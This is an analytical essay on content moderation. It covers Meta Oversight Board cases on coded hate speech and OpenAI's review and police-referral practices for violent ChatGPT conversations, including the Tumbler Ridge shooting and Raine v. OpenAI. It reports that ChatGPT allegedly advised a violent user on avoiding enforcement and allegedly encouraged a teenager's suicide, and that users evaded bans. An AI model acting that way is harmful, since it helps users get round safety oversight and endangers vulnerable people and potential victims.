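The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) concerns two posts from May 2025. In a Brazilian video on Facebook, captioned with a single monkey emoji, two film characters labelled "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" argue over who owns a monkey, under text about boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. In Ireland, an Instagram user posted a video condemning the racist abuse of a Black woman. A commenter looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street with "all the", followed by monkey emojis.

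Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment. Meta's automated systems had detected both but took no action. A classifier rated the Brazilian post harmless, and the software couldn't confidently identify the Irish comment's language as English. Meta did not prioritise the reports for human review, and when users appealed, reviewers left both up. Meta's tools also sent the Brazilian post's initial assessment to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese, a fault Meta says it has fixed.

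The Knin reviewers had no clear guidance on implicit comparisons, but the reviewers in the monkey emoji case had guidance on the code. In its internal guidelines, Meta listed the emoji as a possible way of comparing people to animals and told reviewers to consider the images, caption, main post and related comments. Meta blamed the errors on ambiguity, incomplete reviews, misapplied guidance, and limitations in language and tools. Evidently, an instruction to consider the context isn't enough, and reviewers also need time to look and enough knowledge of the language and region to understand what is there.

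Blocking the emoji wouldn't have solved the problem. The Board examined the 150 public posts with the emoji that drew the most engagement over a year. Most showed monkeys, memes or pranks. In discussions about Black people, some users posted the emoji as an insult, others used it to comment on racism, and some who appeared to be Black used it about themselves.

User reports had also become more important by then. In January 2025, Meta stopped relying on automated detection alone to remove most hate speech. It now generally waits for a report from a user or an escalation from a partner organisation, although it can still act first in a crisis or on other high-risk problems. The change should reduce wrongful removals, but users now have to find more of the hate speech themselves. In these two cases, 74 people reported it and nothing was removed.

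### One image out of eight

Missing context can also make reviewers remove harmless posts. In January 2025, an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem as a carousel, a set of eight images that people swipe through. The poem criticised the government and urged readers to join a protest. The second image suggested that readers might feel unaffected because they weren't gay, trans, female, retired or a student, and it used slurs for gay and trans people.

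Meta's software flagged that image, although no user had reported it. The reviewer who removed it couldn't see the other seven, according to the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* (2025). Meta also recorded a strike against the user's account, and a second reviewer upheld the decision. Readers saw a poem with a gap in it and may not have known that anything was missing.

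Meta lets people use slurs to condemn hateful speech or to empower themselves, but only if their intention is clear. It told the Board that reviewers may consider intent when it is obvious from the content, such as when someone writes that they denounce the use of a slur. Few poets would state their intent so directly. The Board therefore thought Meta's guidance could have led to the wrong decision even if the reviewer had seen all eight images. The same literal approach protected the Knin cartoon and worked against the poem, so making the rules stricter or more lenient overall would have corrected one mistake at the risk of repeating the other.

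The Board recommended that reviewers be able to see whole carousels. Meta replied in *Poem About Political Protests in Argentina* (2025) that this would lengthen reviews and could create backlogs. It may reserve the feature for teams that specialise in context. If carousels made up 10% of a queue and reading a whole one took four times as long as reading one image, total work would rise by 30%. It would rise by 6% if reviewers opened the other images for only one carousel in five. Such selective reading is consistent with the Board's reasoning that reviewers should be able to see everything when they consider it necessary. A model like the one Xenos and colleagues trained to predict when context matters could help reviewers choose which carousels to open in full.

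A later case suggests the trouble with carousels has continued. In September 2025, a Brazilian user posted nine images celebrating lesbian couples of earlier generations. Two of the images contained a reclaimed slur, but Meta removed a different one that contained no slur. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* doesn't explain how this happened. Meta restored the image after the Board raised the case.

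### What Meta agreed to change

Unlike its rulings on posts, the Board's recommendations don't bind Meta. These are the formal recommendations from the four cases with full decisions, and Meta's responses.

| Case | Recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knin cartoon | Say that the hate speech rules cover implicit references | In part |
| Knin cartoon | Tell people who reported a post when Meta reverses its decision | In full |
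| Polish curtains | Say that the suicide rules cover encouragement aimed at a group | In full |
| Polish curtains | Tell reviewers that a flag can represent a group of people | Assessing |
| Argentine poem | Let reviewers see whole carousels | Assessing |
| Argentine poem | Check that moderation tools suit each new type of content | Already does this |
| Monkey emojis | Audit the classifiers' training data for emojis | In full |
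| Monkey emojis | Coordinate the work against hateful campaigns | Already does this |
| Monkey emojis | Monitor hateful emojis around major sporting events | In full |

Meta was more willing to change its published wording and its notices to users than to change what front-line reviewers see or how they should interpret it. Meta says in its progress report that the work on carousels is still at an early stage. Nine recommendations are a small sample, however, since Meta had responded to 326 by December 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026).

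"In full" can also mean less than it seems to. The Board wanted detailed results from an audit of the emoji training data. In an April 2026 update to its *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), Meta replied that the data already included emojis and that it generally updated the data daily. It said only that it would consider how to share relevant insights with the Board in confidence.

Meta's caution about flags is easier to defend. Meta's *Polish Post Targeting Trans People* argues that if reviewers treated a flag on its own as standing for a group of people, they could remove legitimate speech about ideas or institutions. Someone who criticises a movement might well use its flag. But the Polish post also contained a joke about hanging, so guidance to read the flag and the words together would have been enough.

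Better escalation wouldn't solve everything either. In a case about a threatened human rights defender in Peru, the Board found that Meta misread a veiled threat even after the post was escalated. It asked Meta to measure each year how accurately it judges such threats. Meta answered that accuracy is hard to assess when meaning depends on regional, historical or other context, though it is considering a review of sample cases. This real difficulty is also a reason to check accuracy, because Meta has chosen to rely on escalation for implicit hate speech.

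### How OpenAI says it reviews conversations

OpenAI's reviewers read the conversation around a flagged exchange and consider any relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time, according to a description OpenAI published in April 2026. A reviewer can find a violation, identify a risk of violence, ask for a more detailed review, or dismiss the case as low risk. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, with structured criteria for judging the risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

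If it works as described, this process should avoid some of Meta's failures. A reviewer who reads the surrounding conversation is less likely to repeat Meta's mistake with the Argentine poem. The user's past behaviour can provide the context that the biography should have provided in the Polish case. OpenAI's reviewers consider whether the user may commit violence as well as whether the user has broken a rule, so they can raise a case that the written rules don't quite cover. The Knin reviewers seem to have lacked that option in practice. And since other users can't see a private chat, the company will rarely receive many duplicate reports about it.

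However, the lack of reports makes the software's first decision more important. Hundreds of people noticed what the Knin cartoon meant, and their reports gave Meta repeated chances to correct itself. If OpenAI's classifiers miss a coded threat, OpenAI may not get another chance to catch it. Reach can't help rank private chats either, because each one has the same tiny audience. The ranking has to depend on how serious and how likely the harm looks, and coded language can make harm look minor and unlikely. OpenAI doesn't say how it orders the cases waiting for review.

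It also doesn't say whether the reviewers know the language and region of the users whose chats they read. Suppose someone in Croatia asks ChatGPT for a funny children's story about rats who leave Knin on a tractor. The surrounding conversation might contain nothing suspicious, so a reviewer who doesn't know Knin's history could read every message and miss what the story means.

OpenAI limits what reviewers can see about users, and reviewers work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. This protects people the software flagged by mistake, who are probably the majority of those flagged. But a limit could hide an earlier chat, as Meta's tool hid seven images. The company could show reviewers the current conversation first and let them request older ones by giving a reason, which it would record. That would take longer, but it would keep most old chats private.

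The deeper investigation could have the same escalation problem as Meta's process, because someone has to recognise that a case needs it. Structured criteria make decisions more consistent, but reviewers can apply them as literally as Meta's reviewers applied its hate speech policy. That happened in the monkey emoji case even though Meta's written guidance also told reviewers to consider the full context. OpenAI has described how its process should work but hasn't given figures on how often its reviewers get cases wrong.

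Appeals won't reveal many of the missed cases. On Facebook, someone who reports a post can appeal if Meta leaves it up, and that is how the cartoon, the curtains and the emojis reached the Board. OpenAI lets people appeal its enforcement decisions, so it will hear from users who think it banned them unfairly, but nobody is likely to appeal its failure to act on a private chat. The company could have specialists recheck a random sample of the cases reviewers dismissed. They would read far fewer innocent conversations than if they sampled all chats, but they would miss anything the software never flagged.

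### Language models as first readers

Many of these failures happen because human attention is limited. Meta ranks reports because people can't read them all, and it hesitates to show reviewers whole carousels because they would take longer to review. A language model could read every report along with the thread, all the images and the author's biography.

Dave Willner helped write Facebook's first content policies and later led trust and safety at OpenAI. His main point in a March 2024 talk at Harvard, reproduced in *Transcript* (Prithvi Iyer, 2024), was that people are bad at sorting content, even when they agree on the values behind the rules. At Facebook, 12 employees who had spent a year reporting child abuse images independently classified a set of images and agreed only about 40% of the time. Willner says that reviewers can't work with more than about five or six pages of rules, and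 that after using the rules a few times they rely on a rough memory of them. Older classifiers are trained on these reviewers' decisions.

GPT-4, by contrast, could read a written policy and apply it. Within a week or two of trying this, Willner and a few engineers got it to match Willner's decisions more than 90% of the time. A model can also use hundreds of pages of instructions. It responds immediately to a change in wording, so a policy writer can test a rule before anyone enforces it. GPT-4 is now obsolete, and current models should do better.

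The two percentages aren't directly comparable because one measures agreement among 12 people on child abuse images, and the other measures how well a model matched a single person. Consistent decisions can also be wrong. The Knin reviewers cleared the cartoon 40 times, and a model with the same instructions might have done the same. The main advantage of a model is that Meta could have tried the rule on a few similar cartoons in advance, noticed the problem and rewritten the rule the same day.

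Willner admits that models make mistakes and have biases, but argues that engineers can study one model's fixed biases more easily than those of a workforce that keeps changing. At Airbnb, where Willner also worked, outsourced trust and safety staff stayed about nine months on average. The argument holds only while a company keeps the same model, because different models can apply the same rule differently. In Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs, for example, the same definitions helped some systems and hindered others. A company that replaces its model may therefore get different decisions from the same policy, so it would have to test the policy again with every new version.

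Disagreement between models can also show which cases need human review. Suppose two models each miss 200 of 1,000 coded posts. If their errors are unrelated, only about 40 posts will get past both, and a person can review the posts on which they differ. But models often make the same mistakes, as the eight that Patel and colleagues tested did, so agreement doesn't prove them right. Some meanings aren't in the text at all. Willner's example is calling someone an elephant, which could mean that the person is old, fat, wise or a Republican, depending on how the two people know each other.

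A model can also give a reason for each decision, which a reviewer who made a thousand decisions yesterday usually can't. Willner claims only that the reason helps people improve the policy, not that it shows how the model reached its answer. That is probably right for policy writers, but a user who appeals needs more than the policy's wording, which the models in Chance and Chang's audit often just repeated.

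Meta told the Board that it uses language models for a second opinion, mainly on content already flagged for removal. Such a check might have saved the Argentine poem if the model had seen all eight images. It couldn't have caught the cartoon, the curtains or the emojis, because nothing had flagged them for removal. Meta has since begun deploying more advanced AI, which it says can adapt better to regional code words and emoji meanings. To find harm like this, those systems would also have to check the posts that Meta's older classifiers rate as harmless.

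OpenAI lists reasoning models among the tools it uses to detect violations in ChatGPT. If a provider uses closely related models to talk to users and to check the conversations, both may miss the same things. For example, an assistant that takes "roping" to mean dating may not recognize that a user is suicidal, and a related model may then pass the conversation as harmless. A model from another developer might catch the mistake.

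## From a flag to a warning, a ban or a call to the police

A reviewer who finds a conversation worrying must then decide what the company should do. Providers have no public post to take down, so they rely on other responses. The table lists the main ones for ChatGPT, from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Who finds out | What a mistake costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| More careful answer | Often nobody | A less useful reply |
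| Crisis information | The user | Some irritation |
| Ending the chat | The user | The conversation, perhaps at a bad moment |
| Notice to a parent or trusted contact | Someone close to the user | A private matter revealed |
| Ban | The user | The account, unless an appeal succeeds |
| Referral | The police, and perhaps family and employer | A search, an arrest or time in custody |

Weak evidence is enough to justify giving a more careful answer or crisis information, since doing so by mistake does little harm. OpenAI says ChatGPT offers local crisis resources, encourages people to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases tells them to seek emergency help.

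Telling a parent requires better evidence. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Since July 2026 it has also alerted them when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin. OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact, which matters because a company can't know which relatives a user is afraid of.

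A ban is harsher on the user than a message to a parent, but it may do less for anyone in danger. OpenAI says it also bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. Even if this works, the user can move to another company's chatbot, where the reviewers who knew about the danger can no longer monitor it. In April 2026, a specialist in threat assessment, which means judging whether a worrying person will become violent, told Mother Jones that people often get around bans "and keep going".

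A referral, in which the provider reports the user to the police or another authority, is the main way to protect a stranger the user may attack, but it is also the hardest response to undo.

### Why indirect talk rarely meets the standard

OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Roughly, a risk is imminent if the person may act soon, and credible if they seem to mean it and be able to do it. For example, a man who writes that he will shoot his manager on Friday with his brother's rifle has given a target, a time and a weapon. If he writes only that his manager will get what's coming to him, he has given just a target, and most people who write such things never hurt anyone.

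Platforms had good reason to look for specific details. People joke about violence, quote lyrics and threaten each other in arguments, and the police couldn't investigate all of it. But a threat can be real without being specific, as with the veiled threat in Peru that Meta misread.

Threat assessment specialists look for "leakage", the hints that attackers often give before they act. In a chat with an assistant, usually only the provider can see these hints. Specialists have found that before many shootings, a relative, teacher or colleague had noticed warning signs but knew only some of the facts. A provider has a similar problem because it probably knows nothing about the user beyond what they typed.

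Some of the most alarming conversations contained no stated threat. The man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and what happens to school shooters in court, according to chat logs obtained by a local television station. A student might ask the first question and a journalist the second. The accused man also wrote about suicidal thoughts. Three minutes before the shooting, he asked how to ready a shotgun, which would have left a reviewer almost no time to act.

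CNN's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026) describes a Massachusetts teenager who, prosecutors say, had asked for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about the killing of his family. A request for a story about killing one's own relatives should worry a reviewer more than most requests for fiction, even though it doesn't state a plan. A standard that requires a date and a weapon gives little weight to that difference.

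### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. Employees debated whether to alert the police. According to Mother Jones, company leaders decided that the case didn't meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

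Van Rootselaar got around the ban with a second account. OpenAI discovered that account only after the police had named her as the killer, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and finally herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

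OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days later. In a letter to Canada's AI minister that month, it promised to get better at detecting people who evade its safeguards and to set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police, as The Canadian Press reported. The company also said that under its new rules it would have referred the June 2025 account.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

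The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman the same month. On September 2, people who had been at the school during the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, filed 30 more complaints, as Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The government of British Columbia sued on September 21 to make OpenAI repay public money spent after the attack and change how it handles violent conversations.

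The public knew little about the content of the chats until September 24, when Mother Jones published an investigation by Mark Follman, who had read large parts of both accounts. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises the findings. The accounts contained long fantasies about mass killing, discussions of firearms and explosives, and talk of becoming notorious. The user had also uploaded graphic images of violence and self-harm. ChatGPT sometimes refused to engage and sometimes produced violent scenarios. According to Follman, it also advised the user on how to avoid further enforcement. The last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about the timing of school shootings.

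OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account. If the systems hadn't, the company has a detection problem that looser referral criteria won't fix. If they had, someone may have missed a second chance to act, this time with much more evidence.

### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

OpenAI accepts that it flagged and banned the first account and didn't tell the police before the attack. It also says it considered alerting the Canadian authorities in 2025, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. The company says the conversations justified a ban but didn't meet its higher threshold for a referral to the police.

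The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the RCMP. The September complaints also allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators and that Altman approved the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part.

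Some of these allegations have more support than others. Before the lawsuits, The Wall Street Journal had reported that some safety staff wanted to alert the police. The complaint that Bond quotes makes its claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiffs believe but don't know first-hand.

A South Korean lawyer's column, 정 (2026), *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, lists what nobody has yet proved: how specific the 2025 conversations were, who decided against a referral, and whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The column also notes that OpenAI set its own threshold for referrals. A court could agree that the case fell below that threshold and still find that the company had a legal duty to do more.

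We may never know whether a referral would have saved anyone. The police already knew about Van Rootselaar. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point they confiscated guns there and later returned them. The authorities say she used different guns in the attack. A report from OpenAI might have led officers to take the earlier signs more seriously, or they might have filed it without acting on it.

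The plaintiffs also argue that ChatGPT, and the GPT-4o model in particular, was a defective product that accepted and reinforced violent thinking. If a court agrees, OpenAI could be liable for how ChatGPT responded even if it had no duty to report the user to the police.

The cases could also affect how closely providers monitor conversations. 정 warns that a court may hold a company that screens chats and has people read them more responsible than a company that never looked. A provider could reduce that legal risk by monitoring less, which would leave potential victims worse off. 정 recommends that companies decide in advance who makes these decisions and on what criteria, and keep a record that nobody can alter.

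### Raine v. OpenAI

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI employees read the flagged chats and argued about them. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* describes flags that apparently led to no human review. Adam Raine killed himself on April 11, 2025, at 16. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had assisted and encouraged him, according to AI Humanist's *I'll help you with it*. The complaint says that OpenAI's systems flagged many of his messages for self-harm, but that the company never stopped a conversation or sent one to a reviewer. *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI denies the allegations.

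Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* suggests why nobody may have followed up. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. A classifier could therefore have scored Raine's messages correctly even if no team was responsible for acting on the scores.

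Loosening the criteria for police referrals wouldn't fix that, and the police might have been the wrong people to call. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". For a suicidal teenager, the responses in the middle of the table matter more, especially a notice to a parent. OpenAI introduced parental controls that autumn, but they help only if the family linked its accounts before the crisis.

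### Looser criteria and 200 referrals

OpenAI's current criteria allow a referral even if the user never states the target, means or timing of an attack. The company hasn't published the signs that reviewers should look for instead.

Patricia Peck, a Brazilian specialist in digital law, proposes a test closer to the old one. She says in InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report, that a duty to act arises when there is a particular victim, the means are available and the risk is immediate. Her test would protect most people who are only venting, but it might also have excluded the June 2025 account, the kind of case OpenAI changed its criteria to include.

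OpenAI said in *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, published on October 30, 2026, that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown by country or outcome and no figure for any earlier quarter. We therefore can't tell how much effect the looser criteria had.

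For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times as many per month as the violence referrals. Companies have a legal duty to report child exploitation material, and software can match known images, so many of those reports need less judgement than predicting what someone might do.

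OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it links to two news reports as evidence. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who, according to the police, spent almost two months telling ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. State police arrested him on June 19, three days after they received the information. They believed he meant to act by June 20.

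A police official said officers confirmed everything the platform had reported. The farmer denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. The farmer spent 54 days in custody. When the BBC report appeared, prosecutors had not charged him, but the investigation was continuing and he had to wear an electronic tag. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) notes that experts question how far such messages can serve as evidence without the full conversation.

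In this case, the police say OpenAI sent them the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI didn't explain why. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, told the BBC that investigators need the full exchange to see whether the chatbot was reacting to the man or steering him. The officers were in much the same position as the Meta reviewer who saw one image of an eight-image poem, though in their case a man's freedom was at stake.

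The other link concerns a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes what may be the same case, in which a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He recorded the places she went, described where he would wait for her and said he had bought guns, though his lawyer said he had never owned any. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local police arrested him. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

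These are good arguments for making referrals, but not for the looser criteria. Both men had identified a victim and, according to the reports, given a deadline, so the old criteria would probably have covered them too. A better test of the looser criteria would be a case in which the user named no target, means or time but investigators later found real preparations. OpenAI hasn't publicly described such a case.

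In a similar case in Australia, Sydney police arrested a man in October 2026 after he allegedly told Anthropic's assistant, Claude, that he would shoot children at a nearby childcare centre. Prosecutors said the chats showed what was in his mind. His lawyer said there was "no weight behind" the words, which the man had typed under stress after trying to use Claude to treat an ear infection (Singh, 2026, *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans*). Interpol had alerted the police, but IT之家's *悉尼一男子告诉Claude“自己想枪击托儿所”，被警方逮捕* (2026) says it is unclear how Interpol got the chats or whether Anthropic supplied them.

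Any of these arrests may have saved lives, but one or more of the men might never have acted. There is usually no way to find out after a successful intervention.

### Limits that don't depend on intent

In its October post, OpenAI also announced limits on what ChatGPT will discuss. For all users, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons and how the attackers obtained them, even if the information is available elsewhere. It will also avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks caused. According to Bot Mutiny, teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent. OpenAI planned to start introducing the changes within weeks.

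The limits on answers about past attacks apply whatever the user's reason for asking. Historians and people who work on preventing violence will therefore lose some useful answers, but nobody has to judge which users belong to those groups. Such a rule suits information that could help an attacker and helps few innocent people. It wouldn't work for a question about when a building is busy, which people ask for many ordinary reasons.

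### The case against reporting users

A company has to examine everyone's conversations to find a few dangerous users. Many people probably don't know this happens. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* quotes a Futurism report that said OpenAI's August 2025 description of its practice was "buried in the middle of a lengthy blog post". The man in Sydney thought his chats with Claude were private, his lawyer said.

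People also read chats for reasons other than safety review. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that people read real ChatGPT prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. This makes it harder to reassure users that strangers will read their conversations only when somebody may be in danger.

Privacy advocates also worry that an exception made for the worst crimes will grow. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* says there is precedent for using child safety as a "cudgel to weaken privacy protections". Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, has long opposed laws that would make messaging apps scan private messages, even for child abuse images. Whittaker argues that hackers and hostile governments could also use any access created for the authorities.

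That objection applies less directly to ChatGPT, because its conversations aren't end-to-end encrypted. But a large store of readable, sensitive conversations is still a target for hackers, and governments can request access to it. OpenAI reported 146 government requests for user content in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests.

Business customers already have much of the privacy that critics want for everyone. Providers often sell business accounts on the promise that they will examine the contents only in exceptional circumstances, and more than 9 million people use ChatGPT through such accounts. An AI industry source told Mother Jones that these accounts are often "a total blind spot". The risk could be serious, because one threat assessment leader said that most of about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots concerned possible violence at work.

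Mistaken reports can do great harm. OpenAI has cited the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, told Mother Jones that such monitoring "produces lots of false alarms", and that the police often fail to respond properly to justified reports. He still says the companies should be liable when their products encourage harm. Fernandes fears that the police could end up investigating anyone whose words an AI system interprets as a threat.

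Reporting could also discourage people from asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot because they can't face telling a person. If they expect to be reported to the police, they may say nothing or disguise what they mean. The chatbot then can't calm them or direct them to a professional, and the police learn nothing either. We don't know how many people would react this way. The effect would probably be strongest among people who want help, since someone determined to attack can use a model that runs on their own computer.

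People who favour more reporting reply that companies too readily find reasons to stay silent. A threat assessment leader in American law enforcement told Mother Jones that organisations worry so much about making a wrongful report that they "talk themselves out of it". Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to leaving the decision to companies because the people who check the safety systems also profit from the product. Marple wants the law to require reports of violent threats.

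Much of this disagreement is about what happens after a report. A threat assessment team includes people with mental health and law enforcement expertise, who can talk to a school or family before deciding how to intervene. If providers could send uncertain cases to such a team, a mistake might lead to an awkward conversation instead of an arrest. Providers could then justify acting on weaker evidence, although a mistake would still reveal something private about an innocent person to the team.

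### How many innocent people might be referred

OpenAI hasn't published its error rates, but an invented example shows how they would matter. Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million users. Every other input in the example is an assumption, chosen so that the total matches the roughly 200 referrals in the third quarter.

Suppose 80 of OpenAI's users, or one in 10 million, are planning a serious attack. Software flags 60 of them, along with one in 1,000 of the other users, or about 800,000 people. Reviewers then refer 40 of the 60 planners to the police and wrongly refer one in 5,000 of the other flagged users, or 160 people. Of the 200 people referred, 80% weren't planning an attack.

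Now suppose the company tells reviewers to refer more of the doubtful cases. They refer 55 of the 60 planners, but also one in 500 of the other people flagged.

| | Strict criteria | Looser criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Planners referred | 40 | 55 |
| Planners missed | 40 | 25 |
| Other people referred | 160 | 1,600 |
| Share of referrals that are mistaken | 80% | 97% |

Under the looser criteria, the police receive reports on 15 more planners and on 1,440 more people who weren't planning anything, or 96 for each additional planner. Neither set of criteria catches the 20 planners whom the software never flagged.

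The real figures could be much better. If software and reviewers wrongly referred only 20 people instead of 160, two-thirds of the referrals in the strict version would be correct. Some of the people counted as wrongly referred might have made real threats or needed urgent help, even though they weren't planning an attack.

Referrals account for only a small part of the privacy loss in this example, because reviewers would have to read the chats of about 800,000 people, or some 8,700 a day, to find the 200. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material it already has. A better classifier would help these reviewers and the innocent users whose chats they read, but looser referral criteria would give the reviewers harder decisions to make in the same time.
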